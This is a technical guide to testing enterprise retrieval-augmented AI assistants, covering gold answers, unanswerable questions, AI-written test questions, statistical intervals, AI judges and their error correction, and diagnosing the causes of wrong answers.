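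Every gold answer also needs the date from which it applies. If the personnel department adopts its draft and cuts the limit to 15 days, an undated test will mark the new answer wrong and the outdated one right. The owner should have a list of the test questions that depend on each document and check them whenever the document changes. To make this easier, Microsoft's engineers stored a database query with each gold answer, so they could rerun it and send the experts an updated spreadsheet to review. This works for database records, but when a policy changes, someone has to reread it to check the answers.

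### Questions that have no answer

Workers often ask for things that the files do not contain. Of the 322 questions from students in Warsaw, 157 (49%) did not lead to any one page, because some needed personal details or live data and others were too vague. Test-writers usually include far fewer such questions, as Orange did with 15 among its 96. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (2025), a French study that built a due-diligence questionnaire of 121 questions with business experts, kept 22 that did not apply to the company, to test whether the system would decline to answer.

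*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. It groups its cases into six kinds, which might look like this at the example company.

| Kind | Example | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "What will the limit be in 2035?" | The company has not decided |
| False premise | "Why did we ban working from abroad?" | There is no ban, and the policy allows 30 days |
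| Possibly out of date | "Has the limit changed this week?" | The date of the newest policy found |
| Matter of opinion | "Is 30 days generous?" | The limit, without a verdict |
| Source lacks a detail | "How many days do contractors get?" | The policy covers only employees |
| Unclear request | "What's the limit?" | A question about which limit |

The best source of questions that a company's documents can't answer is its search logs, because workers' real failed searches are more natural than invented questions. A tester can also keep a real question and change the documents. Miao and colleagues turned their 491 questions into 983 test items by pairing them with different sets of documents, some of which lacked the answer. With either method, a tester should run several searches and ask the owner before recording that no answer exists, because a forgotten file may contain one. Questions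 whose answer exists but is off limits to the person asking belong in the permission tests.

### How AI-written questions differ from real ones

A language model can write thousands of questions from a company's documents in an afternoon, but these can differ from the questions people actually ask, so they don't replace the steps above. Kucia and Gawlik had Google's Gemini Notebook write 1,851 questions from the faculty's pages and compared them with the students' questions. The AI-written questions averaged 15.7 words, compared with 6.8 for the students' questions, which were typically phrased like "Session end date?"

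The AI-written questions drew on 165 sources, while the students' questions drew on only 53. The academic calendar answered a quarter of the students' questions that had a source. The next table gives the share of questions for which the right page was among the top five results. The students' column covers the 165 questions that had a source page.

| Search method | AI-written questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
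|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search (ChromaDB database) | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Vector search (Qdrant database) | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Vector and keyword search (Qdrant database) | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

A team that relied on the AI-written questions would have chosen the slowest method, which did no better on real students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik say that the ranking reverses, but the difference between 54.5% and 52.7% is three questions out of 165, so the results show only that adding keyword search brought no visible benefit. They also report that a program that ignores the question and always returns the five most requested pages would score 54.5% on the students' questions. When so many questions lead to the same few pages, a tester should report the score for rarely used pages separately.

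Results from Pegasystems are more favourable to AI-written tests. Van Elburg and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 questions for each of four document collections, two of them from the company, and checked whether these questions ranked systems in the same order as human-written ones. They mostly did when the systems differed only in how many passages the search returned. When the systems used different language models, the two orders often disagreed and were sometimes reversed, possibly because the AI-written gold answers favour models with a similar style. Each comparison covered only four or five systems, so the agreement figures are rough. The AI-written questions also misled in Warsaw, where the search methods differed in how they matched the question's wording. AI-written questions therefore seem adequate for tuning the number of passages but risky for choosing a search method or a model.

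Wording may explain much of this. A model that writes a question from a document tends to reuse the document's terms, which helps keyword search in particular. Ma, Wanyan and colleagues (2026), in *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation*, found that models use such terms even when they have not seen the document. In their example, someone searches because a friend is worried about their health after visiting Britain during the mad cow disease outbreak. A person might type "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model's query included "prion disease" and "variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob", which the searcher would learn only from the results. Such terms made up 7.4% of the meaningful terms in 77,004 AI-written queries, although two of the five prompts deliberately showed the model material from relevant documents. These were web searches, and a model knows less about a company's private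 jargon, so the rate for internal questions could be lower when the model has not read the files.

### Repairing AI-written questions

AI-written questions are still useful for covering documents that nobody has asked about yet, if someone rewords them first. The most reliable way to reword a question is to give a colleague the situation without the document, such as "You want to spend August with your parents in Spain and keep working," and have them type whatever they would ask. The human queries that Ma and colleagues used for comparison came from people who had seen only a short description like this.

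If a model rewords the questions, instructions alone are not enough. Ma and colleagues told models to avoid terms the searcher could not know, and gave an example, but such terms still appeared. Generating several versions and choosing those without suspicious terms removed 99% of these terms. Human checkers confirmed only about two thirds of the terms the software flagged, so this filter also discards some good questions. That matters little when replacements are easy to generate.

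Rewording does not help if another document answers the question equally well. A question about the limit on working abroad may come from the policy, but a newer announcement on the intranet might answer it better. To find such documents, the tester can use pooling, which means running several different search methods on each question, combining their top results and having someone check whether any of them should replace or join the gold document. Three searches that return ten documents each give an owner at most 30 to check. For EnterpriseRAG-Bench, the panel of AI judges sorted each document as required, valid but unnecessary, or invalid. A new document needed a majority of votes to become a gold document, and an existing one was removed only if a majority called it invalid.

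Pooling can find only what at least one of the searches returns. Sun and colleagues therefore allow their gold documents to be revised, because checking one newly proposed document is much easier than proving that no better one exists among half a million. Questions that people write from a document also need to be checked against the other documents. Orange's employees wrote each question while looking at a single page of up to 1,000 words, so they could not know what the other documents contained.

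Some questions still have two defensible answers after these checks. The tester can discard the ones a model wrote, so it helps to generate more questions than the test needs. Those written by workers should stay, with a request for clarification as the gold answer, because the assistant will have to deal with such questions every day.

### Keeping the test honest

A test stops measuring an assistant's general accuracy once people adjust the assistant to pass it. Suppose a team tries 20 settings, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each on 200 questions. If their errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 94% by luck. In practice the settings share many errors, which makes this bias smaller, but it is always upwards.

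The usual protection is to split the questions into a development set, which engineers may use freely, and a holdout set, which they see only in a final check. Adobe describes doing this in a blog post about its assistant for marketing staff. Every quarter it samples new questions from real use, has experts label the answers, and divides the batch into the two sets. To change the assistant, a team must show that the new version does at least as well on the holdout set as the current one.

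The two sets must not contain the same question in different words. At Purdue, all the questions from one ticket went into the same set. Barezi and colleagues also removed any test question whose cosine similarity to a training question was 0.92 or higher, so that a problem the same user had filed twice would not appear in both sets. A buyer testing a vendor's product should likewise not show the vendor the holdout questions.

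Dropbox's core test, by contrast, checks changes to the code. Whenever an engineer proposes a change, about 150 questions run automatically, and the results arrive in under ten minutes. They include questions without an answer, questions in other languages and questions that need several connectors. Because engineers see the results daily and fix whatever fails, the score is useful for detecting new problems but is a poor estimate of accuracy. Dropbox also adds questions that the assistant got wrong in real use to later versions of its tests. The tests therefore get harder over time, and a lower score on a newer version does not mean that the assistant got worse. To compare two assistants, a company has to run both on the same version.

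### How much a score can prove

Suppose an assistant gets 180 out of 200 questions right, or 90%. Another 200 questions from the same logs would give a slightly different score. *EvidenT* estimates this uncertainty with the simplest formula for a 95% interval,

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here it gives 90% plus or minus 4.2 points, or about 86% to 94%. The formula breaks down near 100%, since 20 right out of 20 would give an uncertainty of zero. Wilson's interval avoids this:

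[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The 95% Wilson score interval for accuracy is 85% to 93% when 180 of 200 answers are correct, and 84% to 100% when 20 of 20 are correct. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions.

Now suppose a new version gets 184 right, a gain of two points. Its interval is 87% to 95%, which overlaps heavily with the old one. Because both versions answered the same questions, comparing only the questions where their results differ is more informative. If the new version fixed 12 answers and broke 8, two equally good versions that differed on 20 questions would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time. Even if it fixed four and broke none, the probability of a split that uneven would be one in eight. At a rate of 12 fixes and 8 breakages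 per 200 questions, a company would need roughly 2,000 questions for a four-in-five chance of confirming the gain.

For answers scored from 1 to 5, Barezi and colleagues use a paired bootstrap. A program draws 400 questions at random from the 400 in the test, allowing repeats, and computes the difference between two systems' scores on that draw. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the differences. If that range includes zero, they report no difference. By this standard, a small model trained on past tickets scored higher for correctness than the same model without that training, 3.20 against 2.87.

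These intervals account only for the choice of questions, but an assistant may also answer the same question differently on different days. Kolli and colleagues ran each question three times, and between runs the stronger of their two set-ups changed which data tables it used or how it interpreted the question on 41 of the 50 questions. The French due-diligence study collected 20 answers to every question. Repeated runs show how stable an assistant is, but asking 200 questions three times adds no new questions, so it narrows the interval for accuracy across workers' questions only a little.

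### Quotas for rare, harmful questions

Random sampling picks too few of the questions that matter most. If 2% of workers' questions concern something like medical leave or export rules, a sample of 200 will contain about four. Even if the tool answers all four correctly, the confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions runs from 51% to 100%, which is too wide to be much use.

Such questions need their own quota, for example 60 out of the 200. A common rule of thumb is that if n answers contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/n, so 60 correct answers out of 60 would suggest an error rate under 5%. By the same rule, Bloomberg's result of no invented links in about 500 answers suggests a rate of invented links below about 0.6%. If the logs contain too few harmful questions, the document owners can write more. Adobe also has internal experts write questions designed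 to make its assistant fail. A company that does this should keep those questions in a separate group, since they are harder than ordinary ones.

A quota distorts the overall average, so the tester must weight the groups by their real shares. Suppose the assistant gets 126 of the 140 ordinary questions right (90%) and 42 of the 60 harmful ones (70%). The raw score is 84%, but workers would get correct answers about 89.6% of the time, because harmful questions make up only 2% of what they ask. The tester should also report both group scores, because the 70% on harmful questions barely affects the weighted average.

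Adobe has found a way to reduce the number of answers that experts must label. Software represents each question and its answer as a list of numbers, then picks a small weighted sample whose sum is as close as possible to that of the full set. According to Maharaj and colleagues, 100 answers chosen this way estimated the rates of different errors as well as 125 random ones, and 450 did as well as 640. The method can save labelling work on ordinary questions, but it doesn't replace the quota for harmful ones, because a type of question that makes up 2% of the set has little influence on the sum. Adobe's blog post nevertheless presents the method as a way to avoid missing rare problems.

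## Scoring answers with people and AI judges

A company has to compare the assistant's replies with its gold answers. People can grade 200 replies by hand, but few companies can repeat that work after every change to the system, so many tests use an AI judge. In two published comparisons with human graders, the AI judges' mistakes moved the overall score by about ten points, upwards in one and downwards in the other. A company can correct for this by having people grade a sample of the same replies.

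### What each measure counts

Sun and colleagues use four measures in EnterpriseRAG-Bench:

- Correctness is a yes-or-no verdict. A reply passes if it broadly agrees with the gold answer. Different wording and extra detail do no harm, but a conflicting fact or a wrong quantity means failure.
- Completeness is the number of separate facts in the gold answer that the reply states or implies, divided by the total number of those facts.
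- Document recall is the number of gold documents that the search returned, divided by the total number of gold documents.
- Irrelevant documents are those the search returned that are neither gold documents nor otherwise useful. Sun and colleagues report a count instead of a percentage because the model has to process all the irrelevant text, however many good documents come with it.

A fifth measure, support by the cited source, tests whether the document behind a link bears out the sentence that carries the link. TREC, a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a three-step scale. As Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) explain in their overview of its 2025 RAG track, a sentence earns 1 point if the cited passage supports all of it, 0.5 if the passage supports part of it, and 0 otherwise. The points give two scores:

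support precision = points / number of citations

support recall = points / number of sentences

Suppose the first sentence of a three-sentence answer has partial support, the second has full support and the third has no citation. Partial support earns half a point and full support earns one, so precision is 1.5/2 = 0.75 and recall is 1.5/3 = 0.5. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) counts only full support toward recall, which would lower this answer's recall to 1/3. "Citation recall" from two tests can therefore differ for the same answer.

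This example shows how the five measures can differ. A worker asks, "Can I work from Spain for three weeks in August?" The gold answer has four facts: the stay is allowed, the limit is 30 working days a year, the manager must approve it, and the request must arrive four weeks ahead. The first three facts are in the 2026 policy and the last is in a handbook on approvals, so there are two gold documents. In each case below, the search returns ten documents and the reply is one sentence with one link.

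| Reply | Correct | Completeness | Document recall | Irrelevant documents | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first three facts, with a link to the policy. The search missed the handbook. | Yes | 75% | 50% | 9 | 1 |
| The first three facts and "two weeks ahead", with a link to the policy. The search found both gold documents. | No | 75% | 100% | 8 | 0.5 |
| All four facts, with a link to the travel-expenses guide. The search found both gold documents. | Yes | 100% | 100% | 8 | 0 |
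| All four facts, with a link to an intranet announcement that repeats them. The search found neither gold document. | Yes | 100% | 0% | 9 | 1 |

The reply with the wrong notice period does the most harm, yet it matches the first reply on completeness and beats it on document recall. The reply based on the announcement gave the worker a perfect answer, but its recall of zero makes the search look like a failure. Sun and colleagues give this overlap between documents as one reason correctness can exceed recall.

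Some tests combine the measures. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a rule that counts a fact as covered only if the citation supports it. Under that rule, the completeness of the reply with the travel-expenses link would fall from 100% to zero. The RAG track separates vital facts from merely useful ones and scores answers on the vital ones. EnterpriseRAG-Bench treats all facts alike, so leaving out the approval rule lowers the score no more than leaving out a minor detail.

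### How EnterpriseRAG-Bench combines correctness and completeness

The EnterpriseRAG-Bench leaderboard ranks systems by a single number. A correct answer earns its completeness score, a wrong answer earns zero, and the overall score is the average over all n questions:

score = (1/n) × Σ (correctᵢ × completenessᵢ), where correctᵢ is 1 or 0.

| Answer | Correct | Completeness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
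| 1 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | No | 80% | 0% |
| Average | 75% | 76% | 56% |

The fourth answer might contain four of the five facts in the gold answer and give a wrong figure for the fifth. Giving it no credit is reasonable, because a worker can't tell which fact is wrong.

Very different assistants can get the same overall score. An assistant that is always correct but gives only half the facts scores 50%, and so does one that answers half the questions perfectly and the rest wrongly. The first is much safer to use, so a tester should publish all three averages. The choice of measure can also change which system ranks first. In the baseline tests, keyword search had the most correct answers, but the agent had the most complete ones. The score also treats a wrong canteen opening time and a wrong legal limit as equally bad, so testers grade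 errors by severity.

### How an AI judge grades a reply

Small differences in the judge's instructions affect the result. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) instructed GPT-4o to accept a reply if any part of it matched the correct answer, and to reject it if it contradicted that answer. A reply with the right limit and the wrong notice period arguably qualifies for both acceptance and rejection. EnterpriseRAG-Bench is clearer for such cases because it counts any factual conflict or mismatched quantity as an error.

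The judge also needs the gold answer. Without it, the judge relies on what it learned in training, which doesn't help with one company's rules. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes instructions for grading with and without a gold answer. According to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges without a gold answer tend to accept wrong answers, while judges with one tend to mark down correct answers that it leaves out.

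Next, software removes the citations from the reply so that their formatting cannot sway the judge. In its earlier comparison with rival products, Onyx also hid the vendors' names and shuffled the order of the answers. Without the citations, this judge cannot check whether a source supports the reply. That takes a separate step, in which the judge receives each sentence with the document it cites.

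The judge then decides whether the reply is correct without access to the list of facts, and checks each fact separately without access to that verdict. A reply with four gold facts therefore needs five judgements, and a mistake in one does not carry over to the others. At TREC, GPT-4.1 instead checks the whole list of facts at once.

For some questions, the list includes statements that the reply must not make, to catch replies based on a similar but wrong document. For the question about Spain, the list might include "The answer must not give a limit of 20 days."

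The last step checks for documents that the test's writers may have missed. Three AI judges vote on whether each gold or retrieved document is required, valid but unnecessary, or invalid, as they did when Sun and colleagues built the benchmark. The list of gold documents stays the same if even one judge's result fits it. For example, if two judges call the intranet announcement required and the third keeps to the original list, the announcement does not become a gold document.

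If the list of gold documents changes, a model rewrites the gold answer and its facts from the new list. Valid but unnecessary documents do not count as irrelevant. Sun and colleagues score every leaderboard entry against the gold documents from the first release and save corrections for later releases, so all competitors are held to the same standard. A company that copies this procedure should have the document's owner approve each change, because otherwise an AI can rewrite the answer key in response to the system it is testing.

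### How often AI judges agree with people

Raw agreement can be misleading. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, a judge that passes every reply agrees with the experts 90% of the time without telling right from wrong. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed share of agreements and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The judge that passes everything has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1.

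*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 models and three human experts grade the same 1,994 RAG answers against gold answers. Some of the questions came from EKRAG, the collection of NVIDIA's corporate documents. The experts' average kappa with each other was 0.80, and 27 of the models came within one standard deviation of the human level or exceeded it. Llama 3 70B, an older open model, reached 0.81, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.77, so newer models are not always better judges when they have a gold answer to compare with.

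Other studies that supplied a gold answer or a source text also report high agreement. In *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems*, Chhabra, Medrano and Verma (2026) built a judge at Dell for customer-support conversations. It agreed with people 91% of the time on whether a reply handled identifiers such as error codes correctly, and 88% on whether it contained invented information. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a test of questions about the EU's AI Act, a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions, though a sample of that size is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

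AI judges do about as well when they check whether a source supports a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), two people labelled 70 pairs of a clinical claim and a quotation. The AI judge agreed with one of them on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, and the two people agreed with each other on 91.4%. The judge was stricter in all 14 of its disagreements with them. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90.2% of claims and with another on 95.0%, while GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that one of the annotators accepted.

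Even when an AI judge usually agrees with people, its errors can distort a score if most of them go the same way. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, two of the researchers regraded GPT-4o's answers against the official answers and the relevant legal texts. The AI judge agreed with them 88.3% of the time, but it wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed only 0.9%. As a result, it marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while the researchers marked 72.0% correct. The judge tended to fail answers that were accurate but not specific enough. *ECG-LLM* (2025), a test of questions about heart recordings, found a similar pattern. A human expert confirmed every sampled answer that the judge had passed, but also accepted nearly half of those it had failed.

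Other judges are too lenient. For 20 systems in the 2025 RAG track, NIST assessors and GPT-4.1 each checked the answers against the same list of facts. GPT-4.1 gave all 20 systems higher scores than the assessors did, averaging about 34% compared with 25%. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) reports that AI judges were stricter than the assessors in the previous year's track. *SLMJury* (2026) tests small models as judges, and 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best were wrong answers they had accepted. A company therefore can't assume its own judge errs in the same direction as someone else's.

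In both years of the RAG track, AI and human judges ranked whole systems in much the same order, but they differed more on individual questions. An AI judge is therefore more useful for comparing two versions of an assistant than for deciding whether a particular reply is safe to send.

AI judges agree with experts less when there is no gold answer, in large part because experts disagree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), GPT-5.5 matched individual experts' preferences between research reports 68% of the time, while pairs of experts matched each other 58% of the time, on only ten pairs of reports. Stronger models seem to matter more for this kind of task. In *InsightPro* (2026), which scored research ideas, GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59, about the same as the experts' correlation with each other (0.57). The correlation for a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B,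 was 0.43. A company that tests open-ended questions, such as which customers to contact first, should have two people grade the same sample of replies to find out how much agreement is possible.

### Shared errors and favour for a model's own answers

Using several judges reduces random errors but not the ones they share. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) cites an average agreement of 89.4% between pairs of AI judges as evidence that its grading is reliable, but judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a specialised grading model made 92 errors on a benchmark of health questions. On those cases, 55.8% of the verdicts from three general-purpose models repeated the error, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent. A panel of three such judges is therefore much less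 reliable than a panel of three independent ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether judges favour answers from their own model. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), GPT-4 rated its own answers higher than people did, without being told which were its own. Some of this may be deserved, because a strong model often writes better answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) separates bias from better quality by using questions with checkable answers. Models did favour some of their own wrong answers, mainly on problems they solved badly, and reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the effect.

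Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, and then all ten graded the choices on a seven-point scale. Seven models gave their own choices higher average scores. After excluding two judges that barely distinguished between good and bad choices, and adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found a difference of 0.003 points in the average score. But labelling choices as the judge's own raised the average score by about 0.4 points compared with labelling them as another model's, whether or not the label was true. Hiding the source of an answer is therefore a simple and worthwhile precaution. The study can't rule out favouritism towards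 a model's own prose, because the judges had no prose to recognise.

In the baseline tests for EnterpriseRAG-Bench, GPT-5.4 both wrote and graded the answers. All three search methods used the same model, so any favouritism towards its own answers probably affected them about equally and did little to change their order. The gold answer also limits how far a judge can favour its own model. The percentages are less certain, because a judge can miss a mistake that it would make itself. Favouritism is more likely to distort comparisons between products built on different models. A company can reduce the risk by using another vendor's model as the judge. Another model from the same family may not be enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference for the related model's output in nine of the 12 pairings of different Qwen models.

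### Cost, scale and consistency

AI judges are popular mainly because they are cheap. Chhabra and colleagues report that grading one turn of a conversation with an AI judge costs about 1.4 US cents. Hwang and colleagues paid experts an average of $31 an hour, and each comparison of three long reports took 45 to 50 minutes, so it cost about $24. People grade short answers much faster, but they still cost far more than AI judges. The cheapest judge may be good enough for some tasks. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) found no statistically meaningful differences between eight judges on factual support. However, the labels used to score them came from a council of six AI judges, so the result may partly reflect shared errors.

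AI judges make much larger tests possible. In the 2025 RAG track, NIST's assessors had time to grade answers to only 22 of the 105 questions, and only from the submissions each group had ranked highest. An AI judge can grade every answer from every version of an assistant overnight.

An AI judge also applies the same written rules to every answer, whereas human graders get tired and differ in how strict they are. But in the test about the EU's AI Act, the same judge gave different verdicts on some criteria when the researchers ran it three times.

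In other cases, the AI judge grades poorly. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that when a model graded AI answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, its grades differed substantially from the examining committee's. The committee also noted that some of the AI answers could look professional to a non-expert. A company should therefore have people grade answers to the questions where a mistake would do the most harm, and use an AI judge for the rest only after checking it against human grades.

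### Correcting for the judge's errors

To measure a judge's errors, people who don't know its verdicts grade a random sample of the replies it has graded. The tester then calculates two rates: s, the share of right answers that the judge passes, and a, the share of wrong answers that it passes. If θ is the true share of right answers, the share that the judge passes is

q = s × θ + a × (1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction:

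θ = (q − a) / (s − a).

Suppose a judge passes 98% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and passes 80% of an assistant's answers overall. The true share of right answers is (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.98 − 0.40) = 0.69, or 69%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 690 would be right and 310 wrong. The judge would pass about 676 of the right answers and 124 of the wrong ones, for a total of 800.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. They show that a judge overstates accuracy when the true rate is below a / (a + 1 − s) and understates it above that point. For the judge in this example, the point is 0.40/0.42, or about 95%, so it overstates the accuracy of almost every assistant. It also makes improvements harder to detect, because a true gain of ten points raises the reported score by only 5.8.

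Although the same judge passes 40% of wrong answers, it would agree with experts on 94% of all answers from an assistant that is right 90% of the time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a simple comparison with experts can make any judge that accepts most answers look good.

The correction also works for strict judges. In the legal test, the judge passed 85.0% of the right answers and 3.2% of the wrong ones. Correcting its reported score of 62.1% gives (0.621 − 0.032) / (0.850 − 0.032) = 72.0%, the same as the researchers' own figure. The match is exact because the pass rates and the score come from the same answers. On new answers, the correction would be only approximate.

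The corrected score is less certain than the reported one, because people can grade only a limited number of answers. Its approximate standard error is

√[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − a),

where n is the number of answers the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the human-graded sample. Suppose the lenient judge grades 1,000 answers, and people grade 200 others, finding 62 wrong and 138 right. The 95% interval for the true rate is 69% plus or minus about 8 points. If the judge graded 100,000 answers, the margin would still be about 7 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human-graded sample.

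Human grading of the 200 answers would by itself give a margin of about 6 points, so the lenient judge makes the estimate less precise. A judge that passed only 10% of wrong answers would be worth using because it would reduce the margin to about 4.5 points. Lee and colleagues work out when, in general, a corrected AI score is more precise than human grading alone.

Another method, PPI++, makes better use of the human grades. It starts with the share of sampled answers that people passed, then adds part of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the answers and its pass rate on the sample. If people pass 69% of the sample, and the judge passes 82% of the sample but only 80% of all the answers, then the sample was probably a little easier than average, so the estimate moves slightly below 69%. The less informative the judge is, the smaller the adjustment, so with a poor judge the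 result is nearly the same as human grading alone.

A company that compares two assistants needs a human-graded sample from each. Suppose both are right 69% of the time, but the AI judge passes 40% of the first assistant's wrong answers and 55% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more convincingly. The judge's scores are 80% and 85%. If the company corrects both scores using the judge's error rates on the first assistant, it gets 69% and 77%, which widens the false gap from 5 points to 8.

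Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this happens with real models. On biology questions, one judge's s − a was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the corrected scores ranked the better model lower with high confidence. Fiedler recommends checking s − a for each model and treating every corrected score with caution when s − a is small.

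A sample usually contains few wrong answers. If an assistant is right 90% of the time, 200 random answers include only about 20 wrong ones. If the judge passes eight of those, the 95% interval for a, the share of wrong answers it passes, is 22% to 61%, and a reported 80% could mean a true rate anywhere from about 51% to 76%. Lee and colleagues suggest first grading a small pilot sample of about ten right and ten wrong answers, then collecting more of whichever kind would narrow the interval most. Wrong answers from an older version of the assistant could fill the gap only if the judge treats them the same way as new ones, and Fiedler's results show that this is not safe to assume.

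## Tracing wrong answers to their causes

A score shows how many answers were wrong, but not what to repair. An assistant might wrongly tell a worker that the limit for working abroad is 20 days because the 2026 policy never reached its index, because the search returned only the old policy, or because the model received both and used the wrong one. The reply is the same in each case, but the repair could be to a connector, the search settings or the prompt.

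### Asking the failed questions again

The method that separated search failures from reasoning failures on the public benchmarks also works on a company's own errors. The tester puts the gold documents for each failed question into the model's prompt and asks again, with everything else unchanged. If the model now answers correctly, the original error came from what it was given. If the answer is still marked wrong, the model misread the documents or reasoned badly, or the gold answer is mistaken.

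Suppose an assistant answers 60 questions incorrectly, then gets 42 of them right when given the documents. Search then caused about 70% of the errors. With only 60 errors, the 95% interval for that share runs from 57% to 80%, which is precise enough to decide what to fix first.

Some of the 42 questions might have been answered correctly on a second try even without the supplied documents. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) put 20 questions about US company filings to three systems, three times each. In 9 of the 60 combinations of question and system, the verdict changed between identical runs, although the model's randomness setting was zero. The tester should therefore also repeat their own 60 questions with nothing changed. If six are then answered correctly, the supplied documents account for only about 36 of the 42.

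Answering from gold documents alone is also easier than answering from gold documents mixed with irrelevant ones, so a further version that adds the gold documents to the usual search results is worth running. If the model answers a question correctly with the gold documents alone but not with the mixture, the other passages are distracting it. Before running any of these tests, the tester should set aside questions whose gold document the person asking had no permission to open.

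"Search" in this test covers everything between the source file and the prompt, so the 42 errors need dividing further. The tester works backwards, checking whether the right passage was in the prompt, in the longer list of search results, in the index, and finally in the source system. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues automated part of this process at the Canadian company Layer 6, as described in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025). Their program attributes an error to the model if the model had received enough of the right passages. Otherwise it checks whether a reranker, a second model that reorders the search results, dropped them. If not, it looks for signs that the software had cut the documents in the wrong places, and it assigns the remaining errors to the search step.

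The researchers checked 377 errors by hand and chose the same stage as the program in only 57.8% of them. Their published counts work out at 76% agreement on the broader question of whether the error arose before or while the model wrote its answer. Such a program can show which half of the system needs work, but a person should look at examples before anyone rebuilds a component.

The share of errors caused by search varies widely between systems. Search was the main bottleneck on HERB and on Layer 6's original system. But *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) sorted 100 failed answers and found only 19 search misses, against 53 inexact answers, 24 incomplete ones and 4 that claimed too much. One rejected reply was a bare "No" where the gold answer gave two facts, so strict grading may explain part of the difference.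 The table adds a breakdown from a Salesforce blog post by Patnaik, Varma and Muktinutalapati (2026), *Improve Enterprise RAG Accuracy in Data 360*.

| System | Errors | Arose before the model wrote | Arose while it wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, original | 832 | 67% | 33% |
| Layer 6, after changes to the search side | 534 | 46% | 54% |
| Salesforce, after tuning | Not stated | 60% | 40% |
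| Technical documentation assistant | 100 | 19% | 81% |

### Seven causes of a wrong answer

The causes below are listed in the order they arise, from the source file to the finished reply. The examples come from the company with the 30-day limit.

| Cause | What the worker may see | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The document is absent or out of date | "20 days", with a link to the old policy, or "I found nothing" | Repair the connector, sync more often, delete old versions |
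| Documents conflict | 20 days in one reply and 30 in the next | Record which version is in force and let the search use that |
| The search misses the passage, or returns another company, product or year | The limit that applies at a foreign subsidiary | Filter by company, product and date, and keep titles with passages |
| The answer is spread over many documents | The limit, without the notice period from the handbook | Search several times and reserve space for each source |
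| A table or database is misread | The managers' limit, from the next row | Keep rows with their headings, and check queries before they run |
| The model adds something that no source states | An invented rule about tax | Check each statement against the cited passage |
| The assistant answers when it should decline | The employees' limit, given to a contractor | Test with near-miss documents and allow the model to decline |

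### Absent, outdated and conflicting documents

If the assistant answers correctly once the tester supplies the documents, the original error could have come from either a missing file or a bad search. The tester should therefore check that the gold document is in the assistant's index before anyone adjusts the search. *An Agile Method for Implementing Retrieval Augmented Generation Tools in Industrial SMEs* (2025), a guide for small industrial firms, includes a manual check for incomplete data and recommends completing the data or adding sources.

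Adding the file may not be enough. *W-RAG* (Dhulipala, Ombase and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an index of each collection's topics to decide how much text to take from it. A new document affects that decision only after the system re-indexes the collection.

Published error counts provide little information about this cause. Leung and colleagues deliberately exclude faults in the document collection, and a benchmark's files do not go out of date while researchers run it. The search-side percentages above may therefore be lower than what a company would find in its own poorly maintained files.

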